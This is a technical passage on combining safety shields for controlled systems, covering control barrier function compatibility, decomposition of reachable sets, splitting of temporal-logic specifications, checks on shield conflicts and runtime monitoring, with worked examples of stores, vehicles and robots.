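Most of the shields described so far work on a finite list of states, which Meyer and colleagues obtained for room temperatures by dividing them into intervals. Control engineers often work directly with real-valued states and build shields from control barrier functions, which define the safe set with a formula, or from reachable sets, which contain the states that lead to danger. In both cases, components that share a control can conflict, as the forklift's two shields did.

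### Barrier functions

Let the state x be a list of real numbers, let u be the control, and let ẋ be the rate at which x changes. Barrier functions usually apply to systems of the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where f describes how the system moves when u is 0 and g describes how the control changes this movement. A barrier function h gives each state a number that is at least 0 inside the safe set and negative outside it. It is a control barrier function if in every state some control satisfies

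ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α > 0 is a decay rate that the designer chooses. The condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches 0. If h starts at h₀, it is still at least h₀e^(−αt) after time t, so the system never leaves the safe set.

In each state, the condition is a linear inequality in u, and a component shield allows the controls that satisfy it. With several barriers, the composed shield is the intersection of the component shields, so it allows only the controls that satisfy every inequality. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) describes the usual safety filter, which replaces a proposed control with the closest allowed one. The filter considers all the inequalities at once, so no barrier can override another, as can happen in series correction.

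Such a shield is usually not the most permissive one. With a small α, it rejects controls that approach the boundary quickly, even if the system could still turn back in time. The condition needs to change when the control affects h only indirectly, as when a car's brakes change its speed at once but its position only later. For such systems, Cohen and colleagues use a variant that also constrains higher-order rates of change.

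### Two stores that run down

Suppose two stores hold x and y units of stock, and each sells 1 unit per hour. A conveyor moves stock from the second store to the first at u units per hour, or back if u is negative:

ẋ = −1 + u, ẏ = −1 − u.

Safety requires x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 at all times, so x and y can serve as barrier functions. Each is valid alone, because u = 1 keeps x constant and u = −1 keeps y constant. With a decay rate of 1, the barrier for x requires u ≥ 1 − x, and the barrier for y requires u ≤ y − 1. A single u can satisfy both only if 1 − x ≤ y − 1, which means x + y ≥ 2.

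The total x + y falls by 2 units per hour whatever the conveyor does. If both stores start with 3 units and the conveyor stands still, the shields allow the following controls:

| Hours | x | y | Barrier for x | Barrier for y | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | u ≥ −2 | u ≤ 2 | −2 to 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | u ≥ −1 | u ≤ 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | u ≥ 0 | u ≤ 0 | only 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | u ≥ 0.5 | u ≤ −0.5 | none |

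Other conveyor settings would not postpone the block, since the allowed interval always has width x + y − 2. With a higher decay rate α, the barriers conflict only once x + y falls below 2/α, so α = 10 delays the block until the total is 0.2. The stock still runs out after (x + y)/2 hours, and from then on at least one store is short. The joint winning region is therefore empty, although each store's own winning region contains every non-negative stock. In the forklift example, the joint winning region lost only the state (0, 0), because the forklift's moves left the total unchanged.

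### Compatible now, unsafe later

Barriers are compatible at a state if some control satisfies all their inequalities there. Compatibility at one state does not imply compatibility at later ones. A designer who tests the two stores only at totals above 2 will find their barriers compatible, yet every run from those states ends in a conflict.

Compatibility guarantees safety if it holds throughout an open region containing the joint safe set, where every barrier is at least 0 (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2022, *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems*). Any control law that chooses allowed controls and does not change too abruptly from state to state then keeps the system in the joint safe set.

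The stores fail this condition, and shrinking the safe set does not help. Suppose the designer adds x + y − 2 as a third barrier, to keep the system away from the totals where the first two conflict. Its value falls at rate 2 whatever u is, so with a decay rate of 1 its inequality fails below a total of 4. A barrier at x + y = 4 would fail below 6, and so on. Repeating this eventually removes every state, like the repair that deletes blocked states from a finite system, but here the process never ends.

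A conflict inside the safe set may simply result from decay rates that are too low. Nagumo's theorem explains why the boundary matters more. The version used in *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) states that the system stays in a closed convex set exactly when its velocity never points out of the set. This condition can fail only at the boundary, since the system can move a little way in any direction from an interior point. Breeden and Panagou therefore let the filter raise the decay rates when necessary, and prove that the filter then finds a control wherever at most one barrier is 0.

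When applied to the stores, this filter fails only at the state (0, 0), where both barriers are 0. Every run that keeps both stocks non-negative reaches that state, so a designer can't dismiss a conflict just because it affects only one point.

The limit on abrupt changes in the control law also matters, because with sudden jumps the equations of motion may have no unique solution. *Strong Invariance Using Control Barrier Functions* (Usevitch, Garg and Panagou, 2020) shows that a discontinuous control can still keep the system in several safe sets at once if other conditions hold. One of these conditions is that each barrier must be strict, meaning that everywhere on its boundary some permitted control moves the system back inside at a positive speed.

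### A test with weights

Whether barriers are compatible at a state is a question about linear inequalities, so algebra can answer it without a search for u. Write the inequality of barrier i as

cᵢ + dᵢ·u ≥ 0,

where cᵢ and dᵢ are fixed once the state is known. Cohen and colleagues use the following test. The inequalities are compatible exactly when, for all weights λᵢ that cancel the control terms, so that Σ λᵢdᵢ = 0, the weighted constants satisfy Σ λᵢcᵢ ≥ 0.

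To prove one direction, we multiply each inequality by its weight and add them up. If the control terms cancel, the sum is Σ λᵢcᵢ ≥ 0, which does not involve u. If this is false, no control can satisfy all the inequalities. The other direction is a standard result about linear inequalities.

For the stores, the inequalities are (x − 1) + u ≥ 0 and (y − 1) − u ≥ 0. Equal weights cancel the control terms, and the weighted constants then sum to a multiple of x + y − 2. The test therefore gives x + y ≥ 2 again.

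The test must allow any non-negative weights, including zero. Cohen and colleagues state it for positive weights only, though their proofs also use zero. Suppose the stores had a heater with its own control v and the inequality v ≥ 0. No three positive weights would cancel all the control terms, because nothing cancels v. A test limited to positive weights would therefore miss the conflict between the stores, even at (0, 0). The test detects this conflict if the heater can have weight zero.

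The test also identifies a large class of barriers that never conflict. Cohen and colleagues consider a system that has as many controls as outputs and can steer all the outputs independently. Each output has to stay between a lower and an upper limit. The two limits on an output have opposite control terms, which cancel only if both limits get the same weight. The constants then add up to the product of that weight, the distance between the limits and a positive constant, which is never negative. For example, keeping only the first store between 0 and 5 units requires u ≥ 1 − x and u ≤ 6 − x, which always leaves an interval of width 5 for u. The result does not cover keeping both stores above 0, because one conveyor cannot steer two stocks independently.

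Cohen and colleagues apply this to a simulated drone with two controls, thrust and turning moment. Limits on its height and tilt are compatible as long as the tilt stays below 90 degrees on either side. Limits on height and horizontal position do not fit the theorem directly, so they compute safe accelerations for a simpler model that the drone must track closely enough. The theorem assumes controls can be arbitrarily large, but real motors have limited output.

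### A whole region with limited controls

Tan and Dimarogonas check compatibility over an entire safe set when the controls are limited. For a state x, they compute the margin c(x), the largest number t such that some permitted control satisfies every inequality with t to spare. A negative margin proves that the barriers are incompatible at x. A positive margin proves more than compatibility at x, because the inequalities change only gradually from state to state. The same control still works throughout a cube centred on x with side

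ρ(x) = 2c(x) / (L_A‖u*‖ + L_b),

where u* is the control that achieves the margin, ‖u*‖ is its largest component in absolute value, and L_A and L_b limit how fast the control terms and the constants can change.

The algorithm covers the safe set with cubes and computes the margin at each centre. If a margin is negative, it stops and reports the conflict. If ρ is at least the side of the cube, the whole cube is compatible. Otherwise the algorithm divides the unchecked part into smaller cubes. Without a minimum cube size, its answer is exact if it stops, and it always stops when the controls are bounded and some positive margin is available everywhere. Setting a minimum cube size ensures that it stops in every case, but it may then report only an upper limit on the margin. The number of cubes grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the method suits small systems.

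In the paper's example, the state has to stay between two ellipses in the plane, and two controls act on it directly. When each control was limited to between −3 and 3, none of the 200 initial cubes passed. In the second round 3,204 of 4,869 smaller cubes passed, and in the third round all the rest did. The check took 169 seconds on a laptop. With limits of −2 and 2, the algorithm found an incompatible state after 23 seconds.

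The two barriers are compatible in that state. The barrier for the outer ellipse requires an inward push of at least 5.96, and the barrier for the inner ellipse permits at most 6.96. The interval between these bounds has width 1 in every state, because the barrier values always add up to 1. With a limit of 2, however, the controls can produce a push of only 5.6, which is too weak to satisfy the outer barrier even alone. A failed check can therefore mean that a single barrier is invalid under the real limits, and the designer has to determine whether this or a conflict between barriers is the cause before trying to repair the combination.

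### Walls that meet at a corner

Breeden and Panagou give an example in which each barrier is valid under the input limits but the combination is not. A vehicle in the plane controls its forward and sideways acceleration, each between −1 and 1, and must not cross two straight walls that meet at a corner ahead of it. Each barrier keeps the vehicle far enough from one wall to stop in time using full acceleration. To avoid the left wall, the vehicle brakes and accelerates to the right, but to avoid the right wall, it brakes and accelerates to the left.

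If the vehicle heads straight for the corner, it cannot do both. Only braking helps against both walls, and from speed 1 braking takes a distance of 0.5. How close to the corner the barriers allow speed 1 depends on their design and on the angle between the walls:

| Angle between the walls | Design of the barriers | Distance at which speed 1 is allowed | Can the vehicle stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
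| 106° | full acceleration | 0.29 | no |
| 106° | reduced acceleration | 0.60 | yes |
| 77° | reduced acceleration | 0.48 | no |
| 77° | reduced acceleration and a third barrier | 0.60 | yes |

For the reduced designs, Breeden and Panagou compute each barrier as if the two accelerations could add up to at most about 0.83 in absolute value. The vehicle may still use the full range, so it has some acceleration in reserve when both barriers are active. They prove that, if the barriers are non-interfering, this reserve is enough for a control that satisfies both barriers to exist throughout the joint safe set. Barriers are non-interfering if the directions in which they push the control are never more than 90 degrees apart. Two walls satisfy this condition if the angle between them is at least 90 degrees.

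At 77 degrees the condition fails, and the remaining distance of 0.48 is slightly too short. The third barrier treats the corner as if a wall ran straight across the vehicle's path there, so the vehicle slows down earlier. More generally, Breeden and Panagou's algorithm looks for states where at least two barriers are 0 and no permitted control satisfies them all. It groups these states, adds a barrier that excludes one group, and searches again. If the search ends with no such states left, the system can remain in the resulting set forever. Unlike the exact repair for finite systems, this method may also exclude winning states, and it may not finish.

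In a simulation of a rotating body whose sensitive instrument must never point in either of two directions, the original barriers conflicted in two groups of states. The algorithm resolved these conflicts by adding two more barriers.

### Reachable sets, part by part

The other approach works backwards in time from the unsafe states. The backward reachable set for time t contains the states from which the system will be unsafe after exactly time t, whatever the controller does. The backward reachable tube contains those from which it will be unsafe at some moment up to t. A shield allows every control while the system is outside the tube, but at the tube's edge it allows only controls that keep the system out. If the tube stops growing as t increases, the states outside it form the winning region.

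Computing a tube on a grid takes time exponential in the number of variables. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* reduces the time by dividing a system into self-contained subsystems, in which each variable's rate of change depends only on the subsystem's own variables and the inputs. Subsystems may overlap. For example, a car that drives at constant speed and controls its turn rate has a position (x, y) and a heading. One subsystem consists of x and the heading, the other of y and the heading, and the same turn rate controls both. With 251 grid points per variable, computing the backward reachable set took about 80 minutes for the whole car and about 30 seconds using the two subsystems.

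Whether the parts give the right answer depends on the shape of the unsafe set. If the car must avoid a square pillar, it is unsafe only when both x and y are within the pillar's range, so the unsafe set is an intersection. If it must stay inside a rectangular room, it is unsafe as soon as either x or y is out of range, so the unsafe set is a union. The paper gives these results for backward reachable sets:

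| Unsafe when | Controls | No shared disturbance | Shared disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| both parts are unsafe | shared or separate | exact | conservative |
| either part is unsafe | separate | exact | conservative |
| either part is unsafe | shared | not recoverable | not recoverable |

A combined set is conservative if it contains every state from which the controller cannot avoid danger, and possibly others. To avoid the pillar, the car only has to keep one coordinate out of range, so it can choose the easier one and ignore the other. Sharing the turn rate therefore does no harm. A shared disturbance, such as wind, can make the combined set conservative because which coordinate is easier may depend on the wind. The car may be able to avoid the pillar in every wind, even though it cannot keep either coordinate out of range in all of them.

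To stay in the room, the car has to keep both coordinates in range. With separate controls, each subsystem can keep its own coordinate in range. When the subsystems also share a disturbance, the paper proves only that the combined set includes every dangerous state. In fact the set is exact, meaning it includes no other states, for the same reason that shared environment inputs do not make separate shields more restrictive.

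Tubes need more care when the unsafe set is an intersection, because each coordinate may be certain to enter the pillar's range at some time, but they may not all be in range at once. The paper therefore combines the sets for each moment and then takes their union over time. It proves that the tube contains this union, and states that the two are equal if none of the sets is empty.

This condition is not sufficient. Suppose a robot on a line moves right at a speed between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second, and the unsafe states are the strip from 0 to 0.1 metres and everything beyond 100 metres. The states beyond 100 metres ensure that no set is empty. From −1 metre, the robot must enter the strip within 2 seconds. But because it can vary its speed, there is no single moment at which it is certain to be in the strip, so none of the sets contains −1. The union therefore misses a doomed state,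 and a shield built from it could let the robot into the strip. A designer can instead intersect the tubes of the parts. The intersection may include some safe states, but it includes every doomed one, because a system that is certain to enter the pillar is also certain to enter the pillar's range in each coordinate.

### Leaking corners

The remaining case is a union of unsafe sets with a shared control. Suppose the car is driving diagonally into the northeast corner of the room. It can avoid the east wall by turning left and the north wall by turning right, but at some point it is too close to avoid both. Each coordinate's subsystem still has a safe turn rate, so neither tube contains the state. Control engineers call this error a leaking corner, because states where a collision is unavoidable leak out of the combined tubes into the region treated as safe, starting where the tubes' boundaries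 meet.

The size of the leak differs between the earlier examples. For the vehicle between walls at 106 degrees, the separate computations allow speed 1 at a distance of 0.29 from the corner, although stopping takes 0.5. The leak is limited there because a slower vehicle can still stop. For the two stores, neither separate tube contains any state with non-negative stocks, but the true tube for t hours also contains every state with x + y < 2t. As t grows, the leak therefore covers every state that the separate computations treat as safe.

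The error is dangerous for a shield because it makes the set of safe states look larger than it is. Once the car is in the leak, a filter that allows only the controls permitted by both parts eventually has no control left to allow, and applying the parts' corrections one after the other sends the car into one of the walls.

Breeden and Panagou offer one remedy, which uses reduced accelerations and extra barriers. An exact repair must consider the parts together at some point. The designer can treat the union of the separate tubes as the new unsafe set and use it to compute a tube for the whole system. As when a solver first splits a game into smaller ones, this can save work but still requires a computation on the full system.

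Another way to avoid leaks is to accept a conservative result. *Guaranteed-Safe Approximate Reachability via State Dependency-Based Decomposition* (Li and Chen, 2019) does this for systems with no self-contained subsystems. In the paper's example, each of four variables drives the one before it, and the control acts only on the last. The method divides the system into three overlapping pairs of variables and treats a variable missing from a pair as a disturbance. To limit the pessimism, the missing variable may take only values for which a neighbouring pair is inside its own tube. Other values can be ignored because that pair already shows them to be safe. The intersection of the pairs' tubes then contains every doomed state.

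For a six-variable model of a drone with k grid points per variable, this reduces memory from the order of k⁶ to k³. Li and Chen use the same rule as restricted projection to decide which subsystem states are unsafe. This works well for a pillar, but for a room, every state of a subsystem without the car's x position has to count as unsafe, since x might be outside the walls. The result has no leaks, but it doesn't identify any safe states for the car unless some subsystem includes both x and y.

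## How the conditions are checked

A designer who wants to combine shields can run the checks from fastest to slowest and stop as soon as one passes. The fastest checks use only the description of the system, while the slowest explore its states. A pass is equally reliable from any check, but failing a fast check proves little because the shields may still combine safely.

### Reading the model

For each component, the designer lists the variables it sets, the variables that determine its next state, and the variables its requirement mentions. These lists define an influence graph with one node per component. Two components get a link if any of the following holds:

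- Both set the same variable.
- The next state of one depends on a variable that belongs to the other.
- A requirement mentions variables of both.
- The system rejects some combinations of their actions.

Suppose one site contains the two tanks, the two car chargers and the corridor robot from the earlier examples:

| Component | Sets | Next state depends on | Requirement mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
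| Tank 1 | outlet 1 | level 1, outlet 1 | level 1 |
| Tank 2 | outlet 2 | level 2, outlet 2, outlet 1 | level 2 |
| Charger 1 | draw 1 | draw 1 | draw 1, draw 2 |
| Charger 2 | draw 2 | draw 2 | draw 1, draw 2 |
| Robot | move | cell, battery, move | cell, battery |

Outlet 1 links the tanks, the 10 kW cap links the chargers, and the robot has no links. The graph therefore has three connected groups: the tanks with 36 states, the chargers with 4 and the robot with 25. A single shield for the site would need a model with 3,600 states.

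Groups with no links between them meet all three conditions of the product theorem when each group is treated as one component. The designer can build one shield per group, and together these shields allow exactly what a single shield for the site would allow. Inputs from the environment, such as the weather, create no links, because the theorem allows components to share them. The check takes one pass through the description, regardless of how many states the system has.

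Links also join components indirectly. In a platoon of ten cars, each car is linked only to its neighbours, but all ten end up in one group. The check then doesn't help the designer, even though the cars can have separate shields if they rely on each other's guarantees.

### Variables that appear without effect

A link in the graph shows only that a variable appears in a rule. Suppose a warehouse uses one model file for all its layouts, with a rule that a robot loses a step whenever another robot is in the same cell. In one layout, robot 1 and robot 2 drive in different corridors. The graph still links them because robot 1's position appears in robot 2's rule, even though they are never in the same cell.

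Brorholt and colleagues define agent i as dependent on agent j if changing only agent j's policy can change the probability of some sequence of agent i's own observations and actions. Under this definition, robot 2 does not depend on robot 1.

Testing the definition directly is impractical because it covers all policies and runs of every length. Brorholt and colleagues note that an equivalent check on the text of the model is usually possible. When it isn't, a designer can compare single steps. For each state and action of robot 2, the designer computes the possible next states once for every position that robot 1 can take in its own corridor. If robot 1's position never changes the result, then by induction it makes no difference over any run. This comparison involves only the variables in robot 2's rule.

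The definition is stricter than an absolute guarantee requires. If robot 1's driving raised the chance that robot 2 slips from 10% to 20%, robot 2 would count as dependent on robot 1, but robot 2's shield would stay the same. The designer therefore only has to compare which next states are possible.

Whether one agent affects another also depends on which shields are already running. Brorholt and colleagues draw their dependency graph for the shielded system and use it to choose the order in which the agents learn. In their chemical plant, the promise that no unit runs empty means units 9 and 10 are affected only by their consumers. Units 6 to 8 depend on units 9 and 10, which draw material from them, and so on back through the plant. The agents therefore learn in the order 10, 9, 8 and so on, whereas the promises start from unit 1. If the graph contains a cycle, the learning method stops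 with an error.

### Splitting a formula

A requirement in temporal logic may come without a separate model, so Finkbeiner and colleagues look for independent parts in the formula itself. Their fast algorithm has three steps:

1. Rewrite the formula as a conjunction with as many conjuncts as possible.
2. Draw a graph of the outputs, and link two outputs if they occur in the same conjunct.
3. For each connected group of outputs, collect the conjuncts that mention them into one subspecification. Conjuncts that mention only inputs form a subspecification of their own.

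The earlier formula, "o₁ is eventually true, and whenever i is true, o₂ is true at some later point or at once", has two conjuncts with one output each, so the graph has no links and the algorithm returns two subspecifications. If the designer adds "o₁ and o₂ are never true together", the new conjunct links the outputs and the algorithm does not split the formula.

If the check passes, the whole formula is realizable exactly when every part is. The check may fail just because of how the formula is written. For example, the conjuncts "whenever o₁ is true, o₂ is true" and "whenever o₁ is false, o₂ is true" each mention both outputs, so the graph links o₁ and o₂. Together, the conjuncts mean only that o₂ is always true, so o₁ is irrelevant.

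### Dropping assumptions

Many specifications have the form "if these assumptions hold, then these guarantees hold". Rewriting such a formula attaches every assumption to every guarantee, which can link largely unrelated outputs.

For example, let o₁ be a request to a supplier and j the supplier's reply. The assumption is that a reply follows every request. The guarantees are that a reply eventually arrives, and that o₂ follows whenever i is true. The rewritten formula has one conjunct per guarantee, and each conjunct contains the assumption. The second conjunct therefore contains o₁ as well as o₂, although o₂ is unrelated to the supplier.

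The algorithm can drop an assumption from a guarantee if the assumption shares no variables with that guarantee or with the remaining assumptions, and no program can force it to be false. In the example, the environment can always reply, so no program can make the assumption fail. The algorithm drops it from the guarantee about o₂, which splits the formula in two.

The last of the three requirements prevents an error. Finkbeiner and colleagues consider the formula "if i₁ and o₁ are ever true together, then i₂ and o₂ are always true". A program can satisfy it by never setting o₁. Without the assumption, the program would have to keep i₂ true, which it can't do because i₂ is an input. Their method therefore first tries to synthesize a program that violates the assumptions. Any such program already satisfies the whole formula, so the method splits the formula only if it finds none.

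Assumptions may also have to stay together because they jointly provide information the program needs. In another example from the paper, a program must state in its first step whether the input i₁ will stay true forever. Four assumptions about other inputs ensure that those inputs' first values reveal the answer. If the algorithm dropped any one of the four assumptions, the first values would no longer determine the answer.

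Other conjuncts can also make dropping an assumption unsound. Suppose o₁ must always be the opposite of i, o₁ and o₂ must never both be true, and o₂ must always be true if i is always true. Setting o₂ equal to i satisfies all three requirements. The assumption "i is always true" shares no variable with the guarantee "o₂ is always true", but dropping it would require o₂ to be true even when i is false. Since o₁ must also be true then, the requirements would conflict. An extended version of the algorithm therefore drops an assumption only if it shares no variable with the guarantee or the remaining conjuncts.

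### The exact test

The exact algorithm works on a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads an infinite sequence and accepts it if it can pass through marked states infinitely often. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy it.
2. Divide the outputs into two sets, here {o₁} and {o₂}.
3. For each set, make a copy of the automaton that ignores the outputs in the other set.
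4. Run the two copies side by side and test whether they accept any sequence that the original rejects.
5. If they do, try another division. If they don't, keep the two copies and apply the same procedure to each.

For the formula with "and", one copy accepts the sequences where o₁ is eventually true, and the other accepts those where o₂ follows every i. The sequences that both copies accept are exactly those the original accepts, so the split is valid. With "or", both copies accept every sequence, so step 4 fails.

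The algorithm finds every split into independent sublanguages, but it can be slow. The automaton may be exponentially larger than the formula, and there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide n outputs. For 20 outputs that is 524,287 divisions, and step 4 tests each one separately.

A failure of the exact test proves that no division of the outputs gives independent sublanguages, but separate programs may still be possible. The supplier formula, for example, fails the test. In one sequence, a reply arrives, the program never sends a request, and o₂ never follows an i that was true. The original formula rejects this sequence because the assumption holds and a guarantee fails. The copy for o₂ ignores o₁, so it has to accept the sequence, since a late request without a reply would have broken the assumption. The copy for o₁ accepts it too. Dropping the assumption still gives two valid parts. Together they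 are stricter than the original formula, but they are realizable whenever it is.

### What splitting saved

Finkbeiner and colleagues ran the algorithms on 346 specifications from the reactive synthesis competition, 207 of which have more than one output. The fast algorithm took less than 26 milliseconds on each, including the time to drop assumptions. It split 39 of them, mostly into two or three parts.

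They then gave the parts to BoSy and Strix, two programs for reactive synthesis, with a limit of one hour. Splitting let BoSy solve nine more of the 39 specifications and Strix five more. Twelve others became faster for BoSy and nine for Strix, often by a factor of ten or more. This selection shows both large gains and a loss, with times for the parts added up:

| Specification | Parts | BoSy, whole | BoSy, parts | Strix, whole | Strix, parts |
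|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpitboard | 8 | 1,526 s | 2.1 s | 11.1 s | 8.2 s |
| Radarboard | 11 | over 1 hour | 3.0 s | 126.8 s | 11.0 s |
| Buffer, 2 receivers | 2 | 70.7 s | 4.2 s | 534.7 s | 7.9 s |
| Buffer, 3 receivers | 3 | over 1 hour | 27.1 s | over 1 hour | 320.0 s |
| Shift, size 8 | 8 | 0.4 s | 2.2 s | 1.3 s | 3.6 s |

On small specifications like the last one, starting the tool once for each part takes longer than solving the whole specification. The check takes milliseconds, so trying it adds almost no time. The synthesis tool ltlsynt now includes the algorithm. However, most specifications did not split, so the gains are limited to a minority.

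The exact algorithm finished within ten minutes on 235 specifications, ran for more than an hour on 79, and hit memory or software limits on the other 32. It split 43 specifications. The fast algorithm had also split 22 of these, though usually into fewer parts, and had missed a valid split in the other 21. The fast algorithm alone split another 17, either because the exact algorithm ran out of resources or because the split depends on a dropped assumption. The exact algorithm also proved that 90 of the 207 specifications with several outputs have no split into independent sublanguages.

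### Comparing finished shields

Shields that restrict the same actions have linked controls by definition, so the designer must compare their lists of allowed actions. If all the shields use the same model, the designer can do this in one pass through its states. Anand and colleagues' templates allow this kind of check.

The comparison takes a lot of computation when each shield has its own smaller model. Two shields with 10,000 states each have up to 100 million joint states, and a third shield of the same size raises the maximum to a trillion. If the shields have memory, their states must include it. Most of these combinations usually cannot occur, and there are two ways to leave them out.

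The models may share variables. Suppose two shields each track the robot's position, which has 100 possible values, and one private variable, also with 100 values. The robot is in only one place at a time, so only the joint states where the positions agree matter. There are 100 × 100 × 100 of these, or one million.

The designer doesn't have to check these one by one. With three actions, a shield can have at most seven non-empty lists of allowed actions. For each position, the designer collects the lists that each shield uses there and compares every list of one shield with every list of the other. After one pass through the two tables, this takes at most 49 comparisons per position, or 4,900 in total. In the corridor with cell 0 closed, the battery shield uses three lists in cell 1, including one that contains only "left". The keep-out shield's only list there is "stay or right", so comparing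 the lists reveals the conflict.

Leaving out joint states in which the two shields have different positions is sound only if both shields receive the same position at the same moment. If they use separate sensors whose readings can differ by one cell, the designer also has to include pairs of neighbouring positions. On a line of 100 cells, this gives 298 position pairs instead of 100, and nearly three million joint states.

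The designer can also skip checking joint states that the system never reaches. Suppose each store in the forklift example can hold between 0 and 9,999 crates. Each store's shield then has 10,000 states, and the two shields conflict only at (0, 0). If the stores hold 9,999 crates in total, the forklift can reach only the 10,000 joint states with that total, which exclude (0, 0). A search that starts from the initial state and follows the actions both shields allow visits only these states and finds no conflict.

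Such a search proves that the composed shield never blocks if it meets these requirements:

- It starts from every state in which the system may start, including after a restart.
- It follows every successor that the model allows, however unlikely.
- The system later executes only actions that all the shields allow.

Searching a larger set than necessary is also sound. Because the total never changes, the designer could check all states with that total, without working out which ones the forklift reaches. Simulated runs cannot replace this search, because they visit only some of the reachable states. If the stores start about equally full and the forklift moves at random, it takes about 25 million steps on average before one is empty. A simulation of a few thousand steps would never test the states where the shields restrict the forklift.

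If comparing the lists finds a conflict, the search can still show that no run reaches it. A conflict in a reachable state is real, but pruning may repair it.

### The checks side by side

The table also includes conditions from other kinds of combination. For barrier functions, Tan and Dimarogonas add that cubes far inside the safe set need no check if the controls are bounded, which reduces the computation.

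| Condition | Check | Cost | Meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate controls, dynamics and requirements | connected groups in the influence graph | one pass through the description | a variable may appear without effect, or its effect may be harmless |
| A foreign variable has no effect | compare possible next states for all its values | all combinations of the variables in one rule | the effect is real in the model, but the shields may still combine safely |
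| Independent parts of a formula | graph of the outputs | milliseconds in the tests above | the formula may split if rewritten |
| Independent parts of a formula | projected automata | exponential, over an hour for some specifications | no such split exists, but separate programs may |
| Shields are conflict-free | compare lists in the joint states that can occur | up to the product of the shields' state counts | pruning may repair the combination |
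| Safe joint actions are rectangular | compare their number with the product of the agents' action counts | all joint actions in each state | safe masks may exist but must leave out some safe joint actions |
| Entry states are winning | look up each border state in the next region | the number of border states, repeated after each removal | treating the state as unsafe may repair the combination |
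| Barriers are compatible | cover the safe set with cubes | exponential in the number of state variables | one barrier may be invalid on its own, or the decay rates may be too low |

### When the model leaves something out

Every check in the table compares descriptions with each other. If the descriptions omit a connection, the combination can pass every check and still be unsafe.

Suppose the corridor robot also has an arm. One shield protects the battery, and another keeps the arm away from shelves. The model of the arm contains only joint angles, so the influence graph shows two separate components. But the arm's motor runs on the same battery, and the robot uses 2 units of charge instead of 1 in any step when the arm moves. At (2, 2) the battery shield allows the robot to go left, which should leave it at (1, 1), one step from a charger. If the arm moves during that step, the robot reaches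 cell 1 with an empty battery.

Requirements can be missing too. Two robots in neighbouring aisles may stand on the same floor slab, which can hold one fully loaded robot but not two. Neither robot affects how the other moves, and each model is accurate, but no specification includes the slab's load limit.

### What a monitor can detect

While the system runs, each component can compare every observed step with its own model. If the new state is not among the model's listed successors, the model or a sensor is wrong. This check needs one lookup per step and no communication between components. In the robot with the arm, it detects a 2-unit drop in battery charge the first time it happens, and the warning is useful if the battery is still well charged.

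In the two-tank example, the monitor can detect excess inflow to tank 2 only one step before the overflow. Tank 2's shield was designed for an inflow of at most 1 unit per step, so from level 4 with an open outlet, the level should stay at 4 or fall to 3. In the earlier run it rose to 5. Tank 2's outlet is already open at that point, so only a smaller discharge from tank 1 can help, and the alarm has to reach tank 1's controller.

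Monitors can also check the facts that an earlier proof relied on. In the forklift example, that fact is the total number of crates. If someone removes crates by hand, the search through the states with 9,999 crates no longer covers the system. For shields that rely on promises, a monitor can check each promise that is a safety property. For shields in series, it can check that the executed action was on every shield's list.

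Anand and colleagues also consider failing actuators, assuming that the controller can detect at run time which moves are unavailable. Before the system runs, a designer can check that every winning state still has an allowed move that needs no vulnerable actuator. This takes time proportional to the size of the game, and they suggest extra maintenance or protective hardware where the check fails. If the robot's drive to the right is unreliable in the corridor with both chargers open, the check fails only at (3, 1), where right is the only allowed action.

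Monitors can also miss errors in the model, because a step that matches the model shows only that the model was right about that step. In the floor slab example, no variable in either robot's model changes until the floor fails, so a monitor gives no warning. Once a monitor reports a mismatch, the guarantee no longer covers later steps. The designer needs a fallback that is safe in a wider model, such as one where each step may use 1 or 2 units of battery, and has to rebuild the shields for that model before relying on them again.
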